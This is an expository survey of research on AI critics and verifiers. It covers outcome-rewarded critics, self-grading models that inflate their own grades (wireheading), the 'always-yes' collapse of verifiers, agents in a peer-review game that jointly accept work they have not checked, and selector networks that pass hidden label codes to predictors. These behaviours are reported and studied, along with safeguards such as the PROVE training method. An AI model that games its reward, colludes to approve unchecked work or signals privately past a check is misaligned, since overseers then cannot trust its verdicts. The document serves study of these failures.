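Critics trained on outcome rewards have helped workers improve their answers. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded critics by how often a judge model preferred the revised answer to the original. They tested five base models on tasks from dialogue to code. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama critic, this training raised the preference score for revised answers from 70.8 to 81.1, while training on a judge's preferences between critiques raised it only to 72.3.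 The outcome reward also led to higher scores than critique preferences for the other four models. However, these scores measure helpfulness, and a critic can raise them without getting better at identifying which answers need revision.

Some of the improvement may not come from the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained critics for writing tasks. The critic rewarded only for the outcome improved the worker's texts by 2.11 points on a 100-point scale, and a critic rewarded by a judge's rating of the critique itself improved them by 1.90. But the worker gained 0.97 points by revising its text with no critique, nearly half the gain with the outcome-only critic, and an outcome reward gives the critic credit for those improvements too. Under the researchers' own reward, a judge assesses whether the critique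 found a real weakness, whether the worker acted on it and whether that weakness improved. This raised the gain to 2.78 points.

The best evidence for outcome rewards comes from CTRL in its original setting. Xie and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter critic for competitive programming while keeping the worker frozen. During reinforcement learning, the critic's only reward was the test result of the revised program. On the CodeContests benchmark, the worker solved 7.88% of problems alone and 11.76% after one round of criticism.

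After reinforcement learning, this critic's advice broke fewer correct programs. It turned a right program into a wrong one on 0.85% of all problems, down from 3.03%, which was more than a third of the programs that were right to begin with. The macro F1 score of its verdicts, which averages performance on passing and failing programs, rose slightly from 68.55 to 69.10. On JudgeBench, a benchmark that covers much more than programming, the critic picked the better of two answers 64.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

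However, the critic had learned to judge programs before training on the outcome reward began. Xie and colleagues first trained it to imitate critiques written using the test results, which raised its macro F1 from 61.19 to 68.55. Training on the outcome reward then improved its advice while preserving its ability to judge programs. This fits the two-stage recipe fairly well, except that the critic kept that ability without a continuing reward for it. The critic's larger size may explain why, since the CTRL critics that Xi and colleagues trained also gained more verdict accuracy at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion. But the tests determined both the reward and which verdicts counted as correct, so these results can't show whether the critic would flag a program whose faults the tests miss.

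## One model that does the work and grades it

In the experiments with Critique-RL and CTRL, the critic had its own parameters and the worker never changed. Many developers would rather train one model and let it grade its own answers. This saves memory, removes the need for a stronger judge, and allows training on tasks without an answer key. But every update to the worker also changes the grader.

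A model rewarded for answers that it approves itself can raise its reward by giving better answers or by approving more bad ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of its 100 answers are good, and that it approves 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, or 66 in total. If it learns to give 70 good answers and grades as before, it approves 72. If its answers stay the same but it starts approving 45% of the bad ones, it also approves 72. Its reward rises by the same amount in both cases.

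The mathematics is short. Let *π*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and *R*(*y*) the grade it gives that answer. The average reward is *J* = Σ *π*(*y*)*R*(*y*), and by the product rule its gradient is

∇*J* = Σ *R*(*y*)∇*π*(*y*) + Σ *π*(*y*)∇*R*(*y*).

The first term makes answers with high grades more likely, and the second raises the grades of answers the model already gives. The second term is zero when the grader is separate and fixed. *Soft-SVeRL*, a study from the AI company Cohere (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), calls the mixing of the two terms *gradient coupling*.

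Training uses the second term to push grades up directly if the words of the grade get credit along with the answer. If only the answer gets credit, training doesn't directly push grades up, but each update still changes the parameters that produce them.

### When the grade is the reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which the model's grade for its own answer is its entire reward. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own pleasure centres through implanted electrodes.

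They predict wireheading when a model can influence how its reward is measured, keeps that influence from round to round, and earns more from manipulation than from honest work for a sustained period. In the formal version, rewards run from 0 to 1. A manipulating action is always available and always earns 1, while honest actions earn at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1.

Suppose each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by a factor *γ*. Manipulating every time earns 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *γ*), and no policy can earn more. Acting honestly once and then as profitably as possible earns at most *r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). Manipulation is therefore better by at least

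1/(1 − *γ*) − *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *r* = 1 − *r*,

which is positive. For a self-grading model, manipulation means giving the top grade whatever the answer, and this beats honest grading for any model that sometimes makes mistakes.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, but it applies to the best policy, which training may not find. It also doesn't determine how good the answers will be, because once the answer has no effect on the reward, a top grade gets the model the same reward for a good summary as for a bad one.

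Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. An external measure scored every answer. For summaries, this was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. In the first condition, models trained on the external score alone. In the second, they also graded their own answers, but the grades didn't affect the reward. In the third, their grades replaced the external score as the reward.

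When Llama's reward for summaries was its own grade, the reward rose to about 0.95 while Llama's accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under the external reward. On arithmetic, Mistral also inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn to inflate its grades and still do the task.

Much of the inflation on summaries did not depend on the reward. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was ignored. ROUGE may exaggerate this inflation, because it gives low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, models whose grades were ignored showed almost no inflation.

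That condition didn't reward accurate grades either. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) warns that when a model is trained only on answer quality, its self-grades can drift towards a constant, overconfident value. Its remedy is to also reward the model for matching an external judge's scores.

Models can also be lenient towards their own work without any such training. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude. In one test on code, ratings given in a fresh conversation ranked a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. When a model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, this fell to 89%. Just telling a model it had written the patch made little difference. A builder can therefore avoid most of this bias by asking for the grade in a new conversation.

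The experiment by Africa and Ting is a clean demonstration, but it used only two small models and three simple tasks. Few developers would use the grade a model gives itself directly as its reward. They are more likely to ask it specific questions about its work.

### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues do this with checklists. If the prompt is to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist has three questions: Are there exactly three bullet points? Is each about Paris? Does the response avoid the word "travel"? A verifier answers yes or no to each question, and the basic reward is the fraction of yes answers. A response that meets two of the three requirements gets a reward of 2/3 instead of 0.

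When Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, verified its own responses during training without safeguards, its score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, even as the reward it gave itself improved. IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a script can check exactly.

They call this failure *always-yes collapse*. The verifier drifts towards answering yes to nearly every question, whether or not the response meets the requirement. All responses then earn about the same reward, so the worker has nothing to learn from. That would explain why a model stops improving, but not why it loses 19 points. Probably either training rewarded worse responses while the verifier was collapsing, or the changes that made the verifier lenient also damaged the writing.

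Besides gradient coupling, Dash and colleagues blame *correlated priors*. The model has the same habits and misconceptions in both roles, so it is likely to overlook the errors it tends to make. A verifier may look accurate on a standard test set and still be unreliable on work the same model produced.

In a simpler kind of self-grading, a model answers a question several times and a rule rewards whichever answer is most common. Suppose five of eight attempts make the same mistake, two are right and one makes a different mistake. The rule rewards the five mistakes and neither right answer, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found that such schemes drift towards rewarding too much. In controlled tests with the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

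However, correlated priors alone may not be enough to cause a collapse. Dash and colleagues also used a fixed copy of the initial model as the verifier, which had the same priors as the worker but could not become more lenient through training. After 200 steps the worker scored 73.83%, almost the same as at the start. This suggests that gradient coupling caused the collapse, although the run was only half as long and the score might have declined later.

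### More lenient grades or more convincing answers

Freezing the grader's parameters doesn't always prevent harm. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied Scale-RAE, a model that generates images and judges whether they match a prompt. The reward for each image was how strongly the judge favoured "yes". In some runs the judge used the model's current parameters, and in others it used the original ones. Training didn't directly optimise the judgements, so the judge with current parameters could change only as a side effect of the model learning to make images.

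On a fixed set of good and bad images, the shared judge's chance of scoring a good one above a bad one fell from 0.812 to 0.630, where 0.5 is guessing. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812. But the generated images got worse with both judges. Scores on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, fell by 9.4 points with the shared judge and by 7.6 with the frozen one. Most of the decline therefore came from images that scored well because of flaws the judge already had.

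These images looked fine but didn't match the prompt, for example by showing a van instead of a truck. The frozen judge also became less reliable as the images changed. Its correlation with a panel of outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered each school mathematics question several times, judged its own answers, and then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. A restrictive answer format suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

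Zhou then gave the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge, which accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after the first round. The judge had not changed, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the later wrong answers.

When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing cut this to about 1%. This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, while the answer format limited the worker to solving about 20%. A code reviewer rarely has that advantage over the coder. When the worker was allowed to reason normally and got 84% of its answers right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 0.09. The problem is therefore worst when the worker often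 fails, which is also when a builder most needs a grader.

### Safeguards for a shared model

Dash and colleagues use four safeguards against the collapse. In the first, the verifier answers each checklist question several times, and an item passes only if at least 75% of the answers are yes. That means all three answers out of three, or at least six out of eight.

The model also trains as a verifier on labelled examples, which are responses with a known verdict for each checklist item. It receives a reward for matching those verdicts, so answering yes to everything no longer maximizes its reward on these examples.

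Replay extends this training to the model's current outputs, so the verifier trains on the kind of response it has to grade. A replayed output becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes on it are yes, and a negative one if at most 37.5% are. Because those votes come from the verifier itself, replay would reinforce any mistake it makes confidently.

The last safeguard penalises yes votes on any response that fails part of its checklist. Suppose a response about Paris has the required three bullet points but uses the banned word "travel", and the verifier marks that item as failed. The penalty applies to any yes votes on that item, but also to the correct yes votes on the number of bullet points. This may be why a heavy penalty did worse than a light one. The penalty also can't correct a verifier that has fully collapsed, because every response then passes its whole checklist.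 Only the labelled examples could correct such a verifier.

Before training, the model scored 73.89% on IFEval. After 100 steps with different combinations of safeguards, it scored:

| Safeguards | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples, three votes, heavy penalty | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, light penalty | 75.56% |
| Labelled examples and replayed outputs, three votes | 76.27% |
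| Labelled examples and replayed outputs, eight votes | 77.02% |

With the full set of safeguards, the model scored about three points higher than the initial model. Adjacent rows differ by less than one point, and with 541 prompts, some of those differences could be noise.

The worker did much better with a separate verifier. It reached 84.20% with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model as the verifier and 85.00% with the 120-billion-parameter version. Those runs lasted 500 steps, five times as long, but the worker had already reached 82.41% and 84.00% after 200 steps, so the difference in length probably explains only part of the gap.

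The separate verifiers were also larger and better at the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing parameters. The frozen copy of the initial model is a fairer comparison in this respect. The stabilised shared model beat it by about three points in half as many steps, though only the shared model had labelled examples to learn from.

A bigger problem is that the unprotected model collapsed over 400 steps, while the protected ones trained for only 100. The safeguards allow some early improvement, but these runs can't show whether they prevent the collapse or just delay it. The experiments also cover only one worker size and one kind of task.

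A small amount of outside grading may be more dependable. Chen and Pan trained the judge alongside the image generator for a short warm-up, then froze the judge. With no outside grades, the GenEval score fell from 0.495 to 0.449. When outside scorers replaced the judge on one image in 16, the score rose to 0.544, close to the 0.560 reached when a separate judge scored every image.

### Self-grading that held up

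Some models improve while grading themselves. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers improved almost as much as it did with judges of up to 30 billion parameters. In *StraTA* (2026), agents' accuracy at identifying their own problematic steps rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. Their self-judgements added only a small amount to the reward for completing the task, so they could gain little by being lenient. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) even argues that sharing parameters can limit reward hacking if the judge also trains on verdicts from an outside program.

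The model can also compare answers instead of approving them. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. It wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and judged every pair in both orders, using the same parameters that training was updating. When one argument wins a comparison, the other loses, so the judge can't raise every score by becoming more lenient.

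This judge kept most of its accuracy. On pairs where it gave a consistent preference both before and after training, its agreement with human raters went from 82.4% to 82.2%. But the share of pairs on which it gave no consistent preference rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. The model's moral judgement did not improve, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Comparison is also a poor substitute for a reviewer's verdict, because the better of two programs may still be faulty.

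## Agents that review each other for a joint score

Grading by a different agent avoids some of the problems of self-grading. In a team of equals, the simplest way to arrange this is for the agents to review each other, so that each works on its own task and monitors its partner's. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this arrangement in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Their score rewards correct verdicts, so the agents never gain by approving faulty work, but they still came to approve work they had not checked.

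### The peer-review game

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. In each episode, they get separate tasks of the same kind, such as deciding whether a Python function has a bug or answering a question from a database. Each agent can retrieve a raw log of every tool call it made while solving its task. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages, after which each accepts or rejects the other's answer.

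The rules allow an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete raw log. A log typically runs to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but a message can hold only 200, so five messages carry about 1,000. The agents therefore can't send a complete log, and rejecting is the only verdict that follows the rules.

Each verdict that matches the truth about the partner's answer earns both agents 10 points, so they can earn up to 20 per episode. After each episode, they see their reward and which verdicts were wrong, and each writes a private reflection that stays in its memory. Their instructions are to maximise total reward while complying with the verdict policy. The models' parameters don't change during the game, so the agents can learn only from their record of earlier episodes.

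Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE* that, across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs. According to *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article about the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, 66% of all episodes ended this way.

When both agents accept each other's work without the log, researchers call it collusion. "Joint acceptance" is a more neutral name, since the agents often had no agreement. According to Rzeczpospolita, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually took the risk first and the other followed once it had worked. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually decided independently that they could ignore the rule.

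When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but every agent had done so by the sixth. The agents' private reflections help explain the change. After several rejections that the game had marked wrong, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". In the original study's runs, 98 of 100 agents using this model wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first broke it. After such a reflection, agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after any other reflection.

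### Why accepting pays

Suppose the partner's answer is right with probability *p* and the reviewer has no log. Accepting earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*). The other 10 points depend on the partner's verdict, so they don't affect the comparison. Accepting therefore earns more whenever *p* is above one half.

Qwen3.6-27B solved 87% of its tasks, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. An agent that followed the rule would have its verdict correctly marked wrong in 87% of episodes.

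The obvious fix is an extra penalty for accepting bad work, and Luo and colleagues calculate how large it must be. Let accepting earn 1 if the work is right and −(1 + *λ*) if it is wrong, where *λ* is the extra penalty. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is right and 1 if it is wrong. The averages are

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + *λ*)

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

so rejecting earns more only when *λ* is above (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.87 the threshold is about 11. It rises to 36 when the partner is right 95% of the time and to 196 at 99%. A penalty that works for today's agents may therefore stop working as they improve. Very large penalties also make training noisy, because a few rare mistakes dominate the reward.

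The purpose of the rule determines whether this is a fault in the reward. If the designers only want as many correct verdicts as possible, the rule is a mistake, because accepting is the right response to a partner who is right 87% of the time. The rule makes sense if approving an error does far more harm than rejecting a good answer, or if work would get worse once nobody checked it, but the game's score accounts for neither possibility.

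There is good evidence that the reward and its feedback start the behaviour. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), each of 45 pairs of agents played ten episodes with no reward or verdict feedback, and none of the 450 episodes ended in joint acceptance.

The calculation also implies that better workers have a stronger incentive to accept, and the original study's results roughly fit this. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for testing, the five models that solved at least 88% of their tasks jointly accepted in 77% of episodes on average, compared with 49% for the other five. However, Gemma 4 31B solved 86% of its tasks and jointly accepted in only 14% of episodes, so models also differ a lot in how readily they break the rule.

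### Mostly correct, but unchecked

The game doesn't show that a shared score rewards agents for approving. Rzeczpospolita reports that joint acceptance fell from 72% to zero when the researchers rewarded Gemini 3.7 Flash agents for acceptance itself. The newspaper's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify this as judging the work correctly.

The drift occurred because a high share of the work was correct and the evidence was missing. A reviewer that is scored only on its own verdicts would face the same choice between 10*p* and 10(1 − *p*). Sharing the score adds an incentive to persuade the partner, because each agent also gains when its partner accepts its correct work.

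Most of the accepted work was fine. In the run of the untrained Qwen model, agents accepted 145 of 200 answers without the log, and 124 of those answers were correct. But the verdicts were useless as a check. About 14% of the accepted answers were faulty, compared with 9% of the rejected ones, so a user who trusted the accepted answers more would have gained nothing. (There were only 26 faulty answers in all, so the difference between 14% and 9% may be chance.)

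Checking a reliable partner less often can be sensible. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put models in a survival game where checking a teammate's work cost a coin and acting on a wrong answer could be fatal. When one teammate was always right, four of six models checked about 60% to 85% less than versions of themselves that had no memory of earlier games. Models that learned to check less also earned more. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost six times per game, and 99% of its deaths in the harder scenarios came from a penalty for indecision rather than misplaced trust.

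Language models can also check too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner's work. In 32 of them, no test was worth its price. Six of the seven models repeatedly bought tests they didn't need, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32. These scenarios stated the odds and costs in advance and lasted only three decisions, so agents had little chance to settle into a habit.

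### Paying for evidence

PROVE is a training method that teaches agents to follow the rule. The agents still see the game's usual score and feedback, but training uses a separate reward for each verdict:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, answer right | 1 | −1 |
| Full log arrived, answer wrong | −1 | 1 |
| Full log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

A script checks whether the log arrived by searching for its text in the partner's messages. Without the log, rejecting earns 1 more than accepting for any value of *p*, so no penalty needs adjusting as the agents improve. A correct verdict with the log earns 1, compared with 0 for rejecting without it, so the agents have a reason to get the log sent when they can.

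The method also has to determine which of an agent's actions deserve credit. One interaction contains hundreds of calls to the model but only a few verdicts. If every call received its attempt's total reward, training would also reinforce any calls in the better attempts that accepted work without support.

PROVE instead gives each call a reward for the outcome it affects:

- A verdict gets its own reward from the table.
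- A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it can affect what each of them is able to verify.
- A reflection gets the reward of the same agent's next verdict.
- The calls that solve an agent's own task get 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Training then compares each call with the corresponding call in other attempts at the same tasks, so a correct rejection can earn credit even if the rest of the attempt went badly.

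Rewarding the task-solving calls matters because the same parameters do the work and review it. When Luo and colleagues trained a version without that reward, it solved 80.8% of its tasks after four training updates, compared with 86.7% for the full method. Joint acceptance occurred in 25.0% of its episodes, compared with 8.3% for the full method.

The full training run used only 192 interactions of six episodes each. On ten new task sequences, each ten episodes long, joint acceptance fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while the agents still solved 87% of their tasks. When a trained agent had an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. Joint acceptance stayed at or near zero when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

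The trained agents faced more pressure to accept than they had before training, because they rejected more often. When they rejected without the log, the game marked them wrong 164 times, compared with 50 times before training. After this feedback, they wrote a reflection loosening the rule 32% of the time, down from 78%. They accepted without the log after 9% of those reflections, down from 72%.

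These results show that an evidence-based reward can work. Luo and colleagues predicted the effect of an outcome reward from the payoffs rather than training a model on it, so the results don't measure how much worse it would have been.

### Did the agents just learn to reject?

When the log can't arrive, an agent that rejects everything follows the rule perfectly, so the 1.0% figure can't show whether the trained agents based their decisions on evidence or had learned to reject everything.

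Luo and colleagues also tested the agents with a channel that could carry the log, and the results show that the trained agents hadn't learned to reject everything. When the complete log arrived, they accepted 92.3% of the time, and the untrained agents 92.0%. Across all verdicts in this channel, the trained agents accepted 87% of answers, down from 93.5%.

But the trained agents also followed the rule less well in this channel. The script found no complete log behind 41.5% of their verdicts, and they accepted in about 80% of those cases. This is partly because the script was strict. Roughly a third of these acceptances followed a complete log in a slightly different format, and another quarter followed a log that was at least 90% complete. That leaves 24 of 200 verdicts in which an agent accepted with less than 90% of a log.

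Across both channels, the share of faulty answers that the agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4% after training, but most of this gain came from the channel where they rejected nearly everything. In the channel where the log could be sent, they rejected 8 of 26 faulty answers before training and 13 of 28 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One weakness of the reward is that it depends on whether the log arrived, not on whether the agent read it. Because most of the work is correct (*p* = 0.87), an agent that waits for the log and then accepts without reading it earns 0.74 on average. A perfect reader earns 1, so agents have some reason to read, but careless approval is still fairly well rewarded.

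In the channel where the log can't arrive, following the rule also reduced the share of verdicts that matched the truth from 64.5% to 17.5%, because the trained agents rejected a lot of correct work. Anyone using such a reviewer would have to read "reject" as "not verified" rather than "faulty".

A monitor for code can sometimes produce its own evidence by writing a test. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to repair bugs and another to write tests for the repairs without seeing them. A test earned a positive reward only if it failed on the original buggy code and passed on a reference repair. The reward then rose with the test's *balanced accuracy* on up to eight labelled patches, which is the average of the share of correct patches that pass and the share of incorrect patches that fail. Like the verdict reward that Meng and colleagues used for web pages, this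 reward doesn't favour approval when most of the work is correct.

Whether tests helped the repair agent depended on their quality. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained repair agent solved 61.2% of tasks without tests and 57.3% with tests from the untrained test writer. The trained repair agent solved 68.3% without tests and 72.6% with tests from the trained test writer. However, this training needs reference repairs and correctly labelled patches, which a shared score was supposed to make unnecessary.

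### When the reward stops or a partner leaves

A builder who notices joint acceptance might try to stop it by removing the reward or replacing one of the agents. Cahyono tested both on three models, mainly with code tasks and only two rounds of messages. Each pair played until it had jointly accepted twice. Cahyono saved 15 such histories per model and resumed each one under different conditions, so every comparison started from the same past. The table gives the share of later episodes that ended in joint acceptance:

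| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

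The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log, while the usual reward continued. An agent then lost an average of 10(1 − *p*) points by accepting and gained the same amount by rejecting, so rejecting scored higher unless its partner was always right. Most agents still kept accepting. They had only four episodes to adjust, but their behavior suggests that the payoffs better explain how joint acceptance starts than why it continues.

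Cahyono argues that the agents had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, and that their memory preserved this belief. When only part of the memory was erased, joint acceptance continued in eight of nine combinations of model and erased part, although sometimes at a much lower rate.

Replacing one agent ended joint acceptance if the reward had also stopped, because the new agent always rejected. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

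If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. With GPT-6-Luna, joint acceptance happened at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always reached joint acceptance, even when both agents were new. Joint acceptance also came back in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was from a different model family.

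These rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, because the study used only pairs that had already jointly accepted. The behaviour was also less persistent on another kind of task, database questions. In a small test, joint acceptance fell to 1 of 25 episodes when GPT-6-Luna agents were told that the reward had stopped.

The agents' willingness to break this rule didn't spread to more serious misconduct. In another small test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if they honestly answered "no". None of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie. These agents also accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases when the partner had admitted that it might be wrong and asked for a favour.

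Making the rule possible to follow worked much better than the penalties. Cahyono removed the message limit, told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Reviewers that had been accepting summaries now accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The planted faults may have been easier to spot than natural mistakes, since the untrained agents that Luo and colleagues tested accepted 18 of 26 faulty answers even when the channel could carry the log. Still, a builder whose reviewers have begun to approve everything should first check that the reviewers can see the evidence they are supposed to review.

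## Private signals between a selector and a predictor trained together

The agents in the peer-review game accepted work because they couldn't see the evidence. A monitor that can see the evidence can also fail to check it, if it has learned to rely on a signal from the worker instead. Researchers encountered this problem years earlier in a simpler system called *selective rationalization*, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016 to make neural networks' decisions easier to explain.

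One network, the selector, reads a whole text and picks out a few words as the reason, or *rationale*, for a decision. A second network, the predictor, receives only those words and predicts a label, such as whether a beer review is positive. Both train to minimise the same prediction loss, with an added penalty on the selector for picking too many words or scattering them, and nobody labels the rationales. Researchers hoped the selected words would explain the prediction, because the predictor can't use words it doesn't receive. But the selector has read the whole text, so its choice of words can itself give the predictor information.

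### A perfect prediction with a meaningless reason

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy case. Suppose the full text of every review is enough to tell whether it is positive or negative. The selector picks the first word of each negative review and the last word of each positive one. The predictor sees that word with blanks in place of the others, so it can tell which end of the review the word came from. It answers "negative" if it sees "the" at the beginning and "positive" if it sees "glass" at the end.

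The predictor is right every time, so the prediction loss can't go any lower, and a reason can't be shorter than one word. But the word explains nothing, because the selector has done all the classifying and is using the word as a code for the answer. Yu and colleagues call this failure *degeneration*.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves a more general version. When the input fully determines the label, a selector can encode the label by selecting at most one feature, as long as there are at least as many features as labels. In a 50-word review, the selector could signal any of 50 labels by its choice of word. If the loss also penalises longer selections, a one-feature code is optimal, so a penalty meant to keep selections short also favours meaningless ones.

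### Colour words in beer reviews

Yu and colleagues looked for degeneration in the 2016 method, using short reviews of how a beer looks. One positive review described a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass), but the selector picked "dark-brown/black color". It tended to choose colour words in other reviews too. Most of these reviews start with the colour, so the researchers suspected that the two networks had learned a code in which some colours meant positive and others meant negative.

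Unlike the code in the toy case, this one reduced accuracy. The predictor was right on 76.4% of held-out reviews, while a model that read the full text was right on 82.3%. The colours may also carry real information about the beer, so the example is suggestive but not conclusive.

To prevent such codes, the researchers gave the selector an opponent. A third network tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. If *L* is the predictor's loss and *L*ᶜ is the opponent's, the selector pays an extra

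max(*L* − *L*ᶜ + *h*, 0),

which is zero only if the opponent does worse than the predictor by at least a margin *h*. In the toy case, all the real evidence is in the words left out, so both losses can fall to 0 and the selector pays *h*. If the selector takes all the real evidence instead, the opponent can only guess. With two equally common labels, its loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and the selector pays nothing as long as *h* is no larger than that. With the opponent in place, the selector chose "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from the same review, and accuracy rose to 80.4%.

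Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence of a code. They gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text, which makes it easy to encode the label in the choice of words. They then measured how well one network could predict the label from the selected words and how well another could predict it from the remaining words. A classifier given the full text scored 87.1% on these reviews.

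| Selection method | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 method with opponent | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector told the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Selector told the label, with opponent | 85.3% | 73.6% |

With the selector that knew the label, the predictor did almost as well as if it had read everything. But the words this selector left out were more informative than those left out by random selection. The opponent fixed much of this but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and 73.6% is still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

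A selector can also get around this opponent. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, give a counterexample with four film reviews. In a similar one, two reviews are positive ("The film was good" and "The film wasn't bad") and two are negative ("The film was bad" and "The film wasn't good"). The selector always picks "good" or "bad", and adds "The" if the review contains "wasn't". The predictor learns that "The" reverses the meaning, so it is always right. The opponent is left with either "The film was" or "film wasn't", each of which occurs once with each label, so it can only guess. Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim that such cases are likely in practice, but the counterexample rules out a general guarantee.

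### Locked into a poor choice

The two networks can also get stuck without using a code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) considers a text of two sentences, the first of which is better evidence. Suppose that the selector starts out picking the second. The predictor gets good at using second sentences and never sees a first one, so it would do badly if the selector switched. The selector therefore sticks with the second sentence, and the predictor goes on learning from it. The paper calls this *interlocking* and illustrates it with these losses:

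| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The loss is lowest, at 1, when both networks settle on the first sentence. But if they have settled on the second, with a loss of 2, either network would greatly increase the loss by changing alone. A coder that ignores a reviewer's uninformative comments is stuck in the same way.

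The table also shows that, with a well-trained predictor, the selector falls into the trap if it starts out picking the first sentence less than two thirds of the time. Suppose it picks the first sentence with probability *p*. A predictor fitted to the first sentence has an average loss of 20 − 19*p*, and one fitted to the second has 2 + 8*p*. The second loss is lower when *p* is below ⅔, so a well-trained predictor specialises in the second sentence, and the selector can then reduce the loss by lowering *p* further. With the better predictor at each value of *p*, the loss rises from 2 at *p* = 0 to about 7.3 at *p* = ⅔, then falls to 1 at *p* = 1.

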